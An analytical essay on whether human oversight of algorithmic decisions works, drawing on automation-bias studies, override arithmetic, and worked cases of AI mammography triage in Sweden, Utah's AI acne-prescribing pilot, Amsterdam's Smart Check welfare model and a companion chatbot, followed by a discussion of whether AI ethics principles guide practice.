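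He argues that human oversight policies can do harm as well as fail to help, because they make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, partly because judges remained free to disregard them. An agency can defend buying a poor tool by pointing to the staff who may overrule it, and the vendor can call the tool merely advisory. When something goes wrong, both can blame the official who accepted the tool's recommendation.

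Recent experiments support his doubts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. All 44 had taken 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but it suggests that training may not be enough to stop doctors from being misled by AI errors.

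*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how advice from a simulated AI system affected 528 people's choices of job candidates. People with no AI advice, or with unbiased advice, chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice strongly favoured one race, they followed it in up to about 90% of cases. The participants weren't professional recruiters, who might do better. Still, an employer that relies on its staff to filter out a system's racial bias should first check that they can.

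Catching errors may be harder in ordinary work than in these experiments, because real errors are often rarer. If the acne software makes a serious mistake in one prescription out of 200, a doctor who approves 40 a day will see about one mistake a week. After months of agreeing with the software, the doctor would need unusual discipline to read the next file as though the prescription might be wrong.

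### When overrides make results worse

An overseer who pays close attention can do damage too. Let *e* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the overseer changes for the worse. The share of wrong decisions after oversight is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

so oversight reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. Suppose the software gets 40 prescriptions in 1,000 wrong. A doctor who corrects half of them and spoils 3% of the good ones will fix 20 and spoil about 29, leaving 49 wrong. If the software improves until it gets only 10 wrong, a doctor who catches half of those does more harm than good by spoiling more than about 0.5% of the rest. The better the system, the more reluctant its overseer should be to interfere.

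The formula counts all errors equally. If the 20 prescriptions the doctor corrected had been dangerous in pregnancy, and the 29 the doctor made wrong only replaced one mild cream with another, the doctor would be well worth having.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found the same pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%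 and the two together 69%.

AI systems have improved greatly since those experiments, so these averages don't describe current models. The pattern matters more now, because AI outperforms people on more tasks, and adding a person tended to make results worse on tasks of that kind.

Whether overriding an algorithm improves bail decisions depends heavily on the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) finds that in a different court, replacing the judge with a risk score or a language model would have made cash bail decisions less accurate. Showing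 the judge the score did not improve the decisions.

An institution should therefore be slow to assume either that its overseers improve decisions or that they don't. Overrides are most likely to help when they come from someone with information the system lacks, like the doctor who knows about her patient's sick dog. A reviewer at head office who sees only the software's inputs has much less to add.

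A defender of oversight could reply that its purpose is to keep people in charge, even if they make more mistakes. Citizens may accept somewhat worse sentences in return for having a judge decide. That reply works for judges who think for themselves and sometimes get it wrong, but not for an overseer who approves whatever appears on the screen, because then no person is really deciding. A defendant who stays in jail because of a bad override doesn't gain any agency from it either.

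Ben Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both for public review. This requirement could delay useful systems. A small clinic couldn't run a large study, but it could ask four doctors to review a hundred old cases with some errors added, and drop the plan if they missed most of the errors.

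### Signs that oversight is nominal

An override rate close to zero is a reason to look more closely at the oversight. In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, for reasons that included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* (2019) reported this along with the government's decision to scrap the system.

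A low rate can also mean that the system is very good. To find out which explanation is right, a clinic can add a few files with known mistakes to the queue and count how many its doctors catch, much as airports test their staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. The clinic would have to make sure that none of the planted prescriptions went out.

The time spent on each case is stronger evidence of whether people are really reviewing decisions. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payments and didn't deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. Even if that is true, nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The housing clerk in DG Humana's example has forty minutes for 200 names,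 or 12 seconds each, which is enough time to read a name and a one-line reason but not to question the reason.

Some overseers have time but no real authority to refuse, such as the doctors who risk their licences by departing from NarxCare's advice. Officials face a milder version of this problem when a form requires a written explanation for disagreeing with the software but only a click for agreeing. An assessor can ask to see the last ten overrides and find out whether they stood and what happened to the people who made them.

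Overseers also need the means to investigate. An official who suspects that a background check has confused two people must be able to open the original records, call the applicant and set the case aside for a few days without missing a target. The person who cleared Catherine Taylor's name did that kind of work. An equally conscientious official whose screen showed only a score and two buttons would have no way to discover the mistake.

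## Four deployment decisions worked through

Much of the trouble with nominal oversight starts when an institution buys software without working out which decisions the software will make. Before buying, it should establish what it is handing over, how well the system performs, how the system affects people's lives, whose agency changes, and whether anyone can undo the step. It should also write down what evidence would change its decision. These steps lead to very different verdicts on breast screening in Sweden, acne prescriptions in Utah, welfare checks in Amsterdam and a chatbot for a lonely man.

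### Breast screening in Sweden

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second reader catches cancers that the first one misses. The work is repetitive. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Many programmes also don't have enough radiologists. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, software chose which mammograms got a second reader.

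*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results in The Lancet. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with the software and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also used the software's output as they read.

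The trial therefore delegated only the decision about whether a second radiologist would read a mammogram. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

With the software, screening found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear. The gap in detection was wider for women with extremely dense breasts, where screening found 71.1% of cancers with the software and 60% without it, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported.

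The headline percentages can give too rosy an impression, because of how researchers calculate them. They count a cancer as missed if doctors diagnose it between one screening and the next, which makes it an "interval cancer". The share that screening finds is then

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and HealthDay (2026) reports another 1.55 per 1,000 that were interval cancers, meaning they were diagnosed between screenings. Screening with the software therefore found 80.5% of the combined 7.95 cancers per 1,000. Without the software, the rates were 5.0 and 1.76, so screening found about 74%.

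The software helped radiologists find about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, so those women were treated a year or two sooner. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European paper takes as a sign of real benefit. This is a good sign but not proof, because a cancer that would never have caused trouble may also be small. The next round of screening will be more informative, because if the software really finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the same women then.

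False alarms can frighten women and lead to needless biopsies, but the software doesn't seem to have caused more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups among the first 80,033 women. Nobody needs a theory of the good life to see that finding a dangerous tumour early is good for the patient, so a test of flourishing adds very little here.

The women also lost hardly any agency. They had never chosen how many radiologists would read their scans, and each still had a radiologist who could answer for the result. The agency most at risk was the screening programme's ability to change course. The radiologists had 44% less reading to do. If that means 44% fewer readings, the average mammogram had 1.12 readers instead of 2, and only about one in eight got a second reading. A hospital that had kept its radiologists could bring back double reading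 within weeks, but one that had trained fewer because of the savings might need a decade.

On this evidence, a screening programme should let the software choose which mammograms get a second reader, and keep enough radiologists to return to its previous system. The trial does not support removing the remaining radiologist, because the researchers never tested that.

The verdict should be reversed if interval cancers rise above the old rate, or if radiologists find just as many cancers in the next round as before. Software updates need monitoring too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. That update looks like an improvement, but a worse one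 could take the second reader away from women who needed it without anyone noticing. A hospital can check each new version by running it on old mammograms with known outcomes.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's acne pilot delegates more to software than the Swedish trial did, because the software diagnoses the patient, picks the treatment and eventually issues the prescription. It may choose only creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules require it to block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

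For the first 100 patients, two physicians must separately approve each prescription before it goes out, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. For about the next 500, the software issues prescriptions and physicians check them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. Published accounts differ on how often these later reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third, while the state's page describes weekly reviews and then monthly samples of at least 10%. If second-stage reviews are weekly rather than daily, a patient prescribed the wrong cream could use it for seven nights instead of one before a physician checks the prescription.

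#### What the early results can show

The company tested the software on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to its chief medical adviser in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The 95% agreement the software needs to advance is hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians agree with each other. In the state's earlier pilot with Doctronic, the app that renews prescriptions, reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. Because two physicians check each of the first 100 acne prescriptions, the state can make the same comparison in this pilot without extra reviews.

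A clean record in 100 patients would also be weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate of serious mistakes is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the rate of serious mistakes were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 patients. The state therefore couldn't rule out a rate of almost 3%, at which about 15 of the next 500 patients would get a seriously wrong prescription. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, it could rule out rates above about 0.6%.

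The requirement that the software never miss a hard stop has another weakness, because only patients whom the software should block can test it. If there were four such patients among the first 100, software that missed half of all such cases would still have a 6% chance of catching all four. The state says that independent firms also stress-test the safeguards. That is a much better test, because the firms can make up as many cases that should be blocked, such as pregnant patients, as they need.

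Utah has already corrected a similar problem in the Doctronic pilot. That app could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 within each group of drugs. The acne pilot should have a rule like this, because if 90 of the first 100 patients get the same cream, the results will provide very little evidence about the other treatments.

#### Who gains and who objects

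The pilot could give clearer skin within weeks to patients who would otherwise have waited months for treatment or gone without it. Patients check in weekly through the app, which refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. But acne often gets better or worse on its own, so the state would need a comparison group to measure the app's effect.

The terms protect patients' agency fairly well. Patients can talk to a physician free of charge at any hour, without giving a reason. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from selling patients' data or using its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

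In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that nobody had consulted it first. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, mainly because a physician was still approving every refill. That answer was fair at the time, but it no longer applies once physicians stop approving every refill. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raised this objection in May, warning that such pilots lead to human review that is "episodic rather than continuous".

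The board is only advisory, but its protest seems to have had some effect. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, and officials say board members helped develop the acne pilot.

#### What should halt it

This deployment is easy to undo. The agreement lasts twelve months, the state can end it at any time and for any reason, and the old rules then apply again. Irritated skin usually heals, but harm during pregnancy might be permanent.

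The state already has one good automatic brake. After a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, the company must report it within 24 hours and autonomous prescribing stops, with physicians again reviewing every case. But severe injuries from acne cream are rare, so the software could make a lot of mistakes before one of them triggered the brake. A stricter set of conditions might look like this:

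| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The software prescribes to someone it should have blocked, even if no harm follows | Physicians approve every prescription again until someone has found and fixed the cause |
| Physicians agree with each other clearly more often than with the software | The software does not advance, even with 95% agreement |
| Patients who ask for a physician often can't reach one | The company stops enrolling patients |
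| Advance approval takes minutes and catches dangerous mistakes | Physicians keep approving every prescription |
| Patients do no better than similar patients using ordinary online clinics, and pay or wait as much | The state lets the agreement lapse |

The condition about advance approval is the most important for delegation. The company says physicians are available around the clock, so approving a prescription may take very little time. If the physicians in the first stage stop even one dangerous prescription and add ten minutes to the average wait, patients gain almost nothing from removing them. If approval adds two days and changes nothing important, the case for delegation is strong. The state can learn which is closer to the truth from the first 100 patients, provided it records how long each approval took and how serious each disagreement was. It already has reviewers score disagreements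 for risk in the Doctronic pilot.

Sampling needs more care in the last stage. If physicians review a random 10% of prescriptions, they have a one-in-ten chance of seeing any particular mistake. If there were five mistakes in a month, they would more likely than not miss all five. The company should therefore review more of the riskier cases, such as those of patients who report a new medication, and make it very easy to complain.

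On current evidence, the first stage is a sensible trial, and the second is acceptable if approval turns out to add little. The company's adviser hopes eventually to treat patients as young as 13, but a trial on adults can't justify that, because younger patients may describe their symptoms less accurately and may be under pressure from a parent.

Federal law could also end the pilot, whatever its results. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the pilot. The agency could still change its mind.

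### Welfare checks in Amsterdam

Software in Amsterdam also sorted people by who needed a closer look, but while a high score gets a Swedish woman help from another radiologist, it could get a welfare applicant investigated. Investigators can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes turn up at their homes unannounced, and the applicant's money may arrive late in the meantime.

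*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a joint investigation by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, examines the software, Smart Check. The city had good reason to want something better, because more than half of its investigations of welfare applications found no wrongdoing. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more real errors, and they projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

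Caseworkers decided which applications to send to investigators. The city planned for Smart Check to eventually take over that choice, but not the decision about who got benefits. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam, an employee checked every label during the pilot, so Smart Check did not make the final decision on investigations.

#### A careful attempt at fairness

The city's staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The team chose a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to explain. They defined fairness as honest applicants from different groups facing about the same risk of being wrongly investigated.

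They then did something unusual and tested their own caseworkers for bias as well as the software. The direction of the bias kept changing:

| Who or what chose the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch applicants and men |
| Adjusted model, in internal tests | Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally |
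| Adjusted model, in the live pilot, 2023 | Dutch nationals and women |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. To correct this, the team changed how much applications with meaningful errors counted in training, giving less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western applicants. In internal tests, the adjusted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

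That advantage disappeared when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. It flagged more people than it was supposed to and was no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. The journalists found in their own analysis that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later explained that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that turned out to be heavily biased. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the system wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team would have liked about another year to improve it.

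Another year might not have settled the question. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain areas. Checking for this takes a lot of data. Suppose the city divides 1,600 honest applicants into eight equal groups by nationality, gender and whether they have children, and the model wrongly flags about 10% of them. With 200 people in each group, two groups would have to differ by about six percentage points before the city could be reasonably sure the gap wasn't chance. With three times as many applicants, they would still have to differ by between three and four points.

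#### What welfare recipients said

The city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, from the autumn of 2021. The council got some changes, including fewer variables and the removal of age. But in March 2022, before the city had results from even the first model, the council called for the experiment to end because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council also called the algorithm "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications are fraudulent.

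The point about proportion has some merit. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 24 of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 97 honest people, so four out of five people flagged would have done nothing wrong. The real share was probably lower, because Smart Check looked for major errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud. Caseworkers face the same low rate of fraud, so the same problem affects their suspicions.

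The recipients' other objections had little to do with accuracy. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said recipients wanted to know whether the system would benefit them. Henk Kroon, an advocate for recipients, worried that officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls" when someone tried to correct a mistake. Recipients would rather the city had dealt with the rising cost of living, the constant paperwork and the distrust they felt from officials.

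These objections concern flourishing and agency, and the city could have taken them more seriously without compromising the system technically. The council could advise on the project but not block it, and the city went ahead after the council rejected it. Elected city councillors had little more say, since they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after officials had worked on the project for years.

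Stopping Smart Check was right, because it was no better than the people it was meant to replace and it put more applicants under suspicion. Stopping it was also fairly easy, because the city had kept its caseworkers. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

But the city went back to a human welfare process that its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in that process and has postponed it several times. When an institution withdraws a system, it should have to show that whatever replaces it passes the same tests, because otherwise the bias continues with less attention.

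A larger trial could reverse the verdict if it put fewer honest people under investigation in every group large enough to measure, and if flagged applicants could see why they were flagged and respond before their payments were delayed. The people under scrutiny should also have a vote on whether to run it. De Zwart suggested a different project, an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. It might use similar data and make similar errors, but a false alarm would only mean that someone received an unnecessary letter.

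### A chatbot for a lonely man

Daniel, the 29-year-old who spends two hours most evenings with a companion chatbot, has not delegated any decision to it. He decides each evening whether to open the app. The company is deciding whether to deploy the chatbot to people like him, which includes deciding how hard it should try to keep him talking.

The chatbot is certainly competent at conversation, but it is much less clear whether it relieves loneliness, because the trials so far are short and their average effects small. Daniel's main loss so far seems to be the football game he dropped. He can delete the app in seconds, but his old team may not take him back if it has filled his place, and he may find it harder to approach a group of strangers than he did a year ago.

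Suppose Daniel knows all this and still wants the chatbot. A company could use any of three rules to decide whether to offer it. It could weigh the gains in one part of his life against the losses in another. It could set a floor and refuse to offer any product that pushes a person below it. Or it could require only informed consent and let any adult who understands the risks choose.

To see where the rules give different results, suppose the company can predict how three users would rate their happiness and their relationships from 0 to 10. Weighing counts the two scores equally. Under the floor rule, a product fails if it pushes either score below 4 for any user, or lowers a score that is already below 4.

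| User | Happiness | Relationships | Knows the risks | Weighing | Floor | Informed consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 4 → 7 | 5 → 3 | Yes | Offer | Refuse | Offer |
| Housebound widower | 3 → 5 | 2 → 2 | No | Offer | Offer | Refuse |
| Student with many friends | 6 → 7 | 9 → 6 | Yes | Refuse | Offer | Offer |

Each of these three cases fails a different rule and passes the other two. Daniel gains more points for happiness than he loses for friendships, but he ends up below the floor. The widower gains and loses nothing, but he hasn't given informed consent, because nobody has told him that the company may change the chatbot's personality or close it down. The student stays well above the floor and knows what she is doing, but she loses more than she gains.

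#### Problems with each rule

Doubling the weight given to relationships reverses the verdict on Daniel. The company could let him choose his own weights, but he would probably choose ones that allowed what he already wanted, and the rule would then add little to informed consent.

A floor protects people from gradually losing something they might never have agreed to give up all at once. But refusing Daniel because his relationships score would fall from 5 to 3 means overruling a competent adult for his own good. A monk or a long-distance sailor might also score 3, and few people would want a company to stop them.

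Informed consent respects his choice but may not last, since the chatbot could change what he wants. It also covers only him, not a flatmate who is losing a friend to the app. And it requires the company to know and disclose the long-term effects, which nobody has measured well.

A better floor for adults would protect what Daniel is able to do without requiring him to do it, as London and Heidari's model does. He would fall below it if he became too anxious to go back to football, but not if he preferred to stay in. This floor would let the monk and the sailor live in solitude, and would conflict with Daniel's choice only if the chatbot had begun to take away his other choices.

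The company could then combine the rules. It would have to tell users the risks and get their agreement, ask for that agreement again every few months, and design the app so that people remain able to live without it. As long as the company met these requirements, Daniel could weigh the app's effects himself. The company would still need to weigh effects when choosing between designs, such as whether the chatbot should say it misses him.

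These conditions would permit a chatbot for Daniel, but not one that made him feel guilty for leaving.

#### When to withdraw it

The company needs a way to find out whether users can still manage without the app. It could ask a random group of volunteers to take two weeks off every three months, and check whether they cope as well as they did at the start. If many of them found each break harder than the last, or began declining invitations they would once have accepted, the company should stop enrolling new users and change the design.

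Evidence from a long randomised trial would count for more. If, after a year, people given the chatbot were clearly less able to start or keep friendships than people without it, informed consent would no longer be enough, because the product would be removing options that users expected to keep. If they were just as able, or if the conversations gave them the confidence to meet people, there would be little case for restrictions on adults.

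Existing users would need a more gradual withdrawal. The widower, for example, may have no other company in the evenings, and nobody can provide him with an equivalent friend. Utah, by contrast, can end its acne pilot overnight because patients can get the same cream from a doctor.

### Where the two criteria made a difference

One way to test whether flourishing and agency have earned their place is to leave them out and see whether the verdict changes.

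Considering human agency hardly changes the decision in Sweden. The figures for cancers found, false alarms and reading time are enough to justify using the software. Agency adds a reason to keep more radiologists than the daily work requires, but a hospital worried only about software failure would probably keep them too.

In Utah, whether the software may prescribe depends mostly on safety and cost. Agency affects the terms on which it may prescribe, because an accurate app could leave patients with no way to ask for a person or question a treatment, and this would not lower its agreement rate. Considering flourishing adds little to what a dermatologist would measure anyway, at least while the app treats only mild acne in adults.

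The Amsterdam case is less straightforward. Problems with accuracy and bias were enough to end the pilot in 2023, but well before anyone had those results, the Participation Council had asked whether the system would help recipients. If the city had required a good answer, it might have built something else. Flourishing and agency would also have mattered as criteria if the pilot had succeeded. Suppose Smart Check had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers, with no measurable bias. If accuracy, safety and cost were the only criteria, the city should have adopted it. But the recipients would still have had a serious complaint, because the city would have imposed a system of suspicion on them after they had asked it not to.

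The ordinary measures help little in deciding whether to deploy Daniel's chatbot. Accuracy barely applies to a conversation about his day, the app is cheap, and a reviewer checking for dangerous advice would find none. A reviewer who didn't consider flourishing and agency would approve the chatbot without noticing that Daniel had stopped playing football.

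## The objection that the criteria are too vague to guide practice

A sceptic could reply that nobody needs a theory of flourishing to notice that Daniel has stopped playing football. Another reviewer could even approve the chatbot by arguing that it helps Daniel flourish because it makes him happier. A criterion that supports whatever its user already believes gives little guidance.

People who call flourishing and agency vague may have different complaints in mind. One is that the words have no agreed meaning, since a person's flourishing could be their contentment or their friendships, depending on the theory. Another is that the words give too little guidance about what to do. Two clinic managers could agree that agency means having a say in one's treatment and still disagree about whether a phone number at the bottom of an email gives patients a say.

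Others complain that the terms "human flourishing" and "human agency" hide disagreement. A trade union and a software company could sign the same statement in favour of human agency even if the union meant that workers can refuse a new system and the company meant that customers can choose between products. They might not notice the difference until they had to decide something together. Some critics also think organisations use the terms to look ethical without changing anything.

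These complaints need different remedies. A better definition might help the two managers, but it wouldn't stop a company from publishing the definition and then ignoring it.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many had adopted principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Those principles have influenced how doctors behave, but Mittelstadt argues that they did so with the help of four things that AI development lacks.

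Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a professional duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and most work for companies whose main duties are to shareholders. When a principle conflicts with profit, people therefore compete over it instead of working towards a common goal.

Doctors also have a long record of what good and bad practice look like. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, gave doctors a paternalistic duty to benefit their patients. Respect for patients' choices came much later, partly because of scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi medical experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated.

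Medicine also has tested ways of turning principles into practice, including ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents from earlier cases. A doctor follows her hospital's consent policy, written with respect for autonomy in mind, and rarely reasons from the principle itself. If she ignores the policy, she can face a malpractice claim or lose her licence. A professional body for computing can do little more than expel a member, who can still write software.

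Mittelstadt thinks it is too early to celebrate agreement on principles. He describes fairness and dignity as "essentially contested concepts", which reasonable people interpret differently because of their wider moral and political views. Agreement on the word does not justify any particular rule derived from it, so each step from principle to rule needs its own defence.

His argument is about the people who build AI, and it applies less well to some of the people who deploy it. The acne clinic's doctors have duties to patients and can lose their licences, so its staff would have some idea how to follow an instruction to protect patients' agency. The company behind Daniel's chatbot has none of medicine's four advantages, so the same instruction would give Daniel very little protection.

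Mittelstadt also wrote before the EU adopted its AI Act. He accepted that the principles would have succeeded if they led to a legal framework with clear duties towards users. The Act partly provides such a framework. The Future of Life Institute's declaration is closer to what he had in mind, because it would hold AI systems in health, finance, law and therapy to the duties that human professionals owe their clients. Mittelstadt also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police.

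### Munn's case against principles

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that AI principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. He also calls the enthusiasm for them dangerous, because it takes money and expertise away from more effective work.

Well-being is one of Munn's examples of a meaningless principle. Under a set of principles from Montreal, AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but Munn points out that information technology can support human flourishing by helping people communicate and trade while its carbon emissions harm other creatures. The oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI in the name of sustainability. He thinks companies can define such words to fit products they have already decided to sell.

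He calls the principles "isolated" because they cover a product but not the industry that makes it. He cites a survey of more than 200 experienced women in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances, and research showing that computer science courses often leave ethics to the last few sessions, if there is time. To show that the principles are toothless, he describes an outside council that Google announced in 2019, which would have reviewed its AI projects without the power to veto any of them.

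The complaint that the criteria lack enforcement is convincing, but it is separate from the complaint that they are vague. Companies can ignore even a precise rule if they face no penalty for breaking it.

Munn could point out the conflict between people and other creatures in the Montreal example only because he and his readers know roughly what "well-being" is, so the example doesn't show that the term is meaningless. The principle even made the conflict easier to see, because it covers other creatures as well as people. It lacks a rule for resolving such conflicts, but someone could add one.

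Munn recommends two alternatives. The narrower one is technical work on accuracy and auditing, such as balancing a set of photographs by gender and skin type so that software misidentifies fewer dark-skinned faces. This is useful, though someone still has to decide which errors matter most. The broader one, which he calls AI justice, concerns oppression and the distribution of power. It includes developers working with neglected groups so that AI contributes to "their well-being". But he lists both justice and well-being among the contested terms that make principles hard to apply. He also gives no estimate of how much money or expertise the principles divert.

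### Do principles change what people do?

Munn cites an experiment in which researchers told some software engineering students and professional developers to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. Their decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group. In another study, researchers interviewed people at five companies that were developing AI. All of them said that ethics was important but that their development practices didn't take it into account.

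Mittelstadt describes a review that pooled research on codes of conduct in many kinds of organisation. The review found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one in Munn's title. Reading a general code once is very different from working under one, and organisations that enforce their codes may be better run in other ways. But a company that only announces its commitment to human flourishing has no reason to expect its staff to act differently.

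Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied how OpenAI talks about ethics in public. Of 424 articles that the company published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, only 16 used the word "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. In 2024 the articles mentioned ethics 7 times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times. The company's research publications used "ethics" or a related word more often, in 31 of 180 cases.

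Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and that this is evidence of "ethics washing", or using ethics to improve a company's reputation without accepting any real constraint. The counts support the first claim much better than the second, because a company that hardly ever uses the word "ethics" can't be improving its reputation much that way, though it might use "safety" for the same purpose.

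Counting words can also mislead. Many of OpenAI's early uses of "policy" weren't about governance, because in machine learning a policy is the method by which a program chooses its actions. More importantly, the study didn't compare the company's words with its conduct, though it recommends this as a next step. The frequency of the word "agency" therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI protects users' agency, which it could do under the heading of safety.

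### The same word for and against regulation

"Flourishing" has become a popular word on both sides of the American debate about regulating AI. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) makes it national policy to strengthen America's dominance in AI "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The order revoked existing AI policies that it describes as barriers to innovation. It also directed officials to review all government actions under President Biden's order on AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. In a second order that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump accused Biden of trying "to paralyze this industry".

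The Pro-Human AI Declaration uses the same word in its preamble, then demands a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said that every decision about AI should involve asking "is it promoting human flourishing" (Deseret News, 2025). In the same speech, he proposed possible regulations to protect people from harm.

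The two uses of the word soon conflicted. In February 2026 a Republican legislator in Utah was sponsoring HB 286, a bill on AI transparency and children's safety, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was pressing him to drop it. The White House's one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The legislative session ended without the bill becoming law, though KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* predicts that a narrower version will return.

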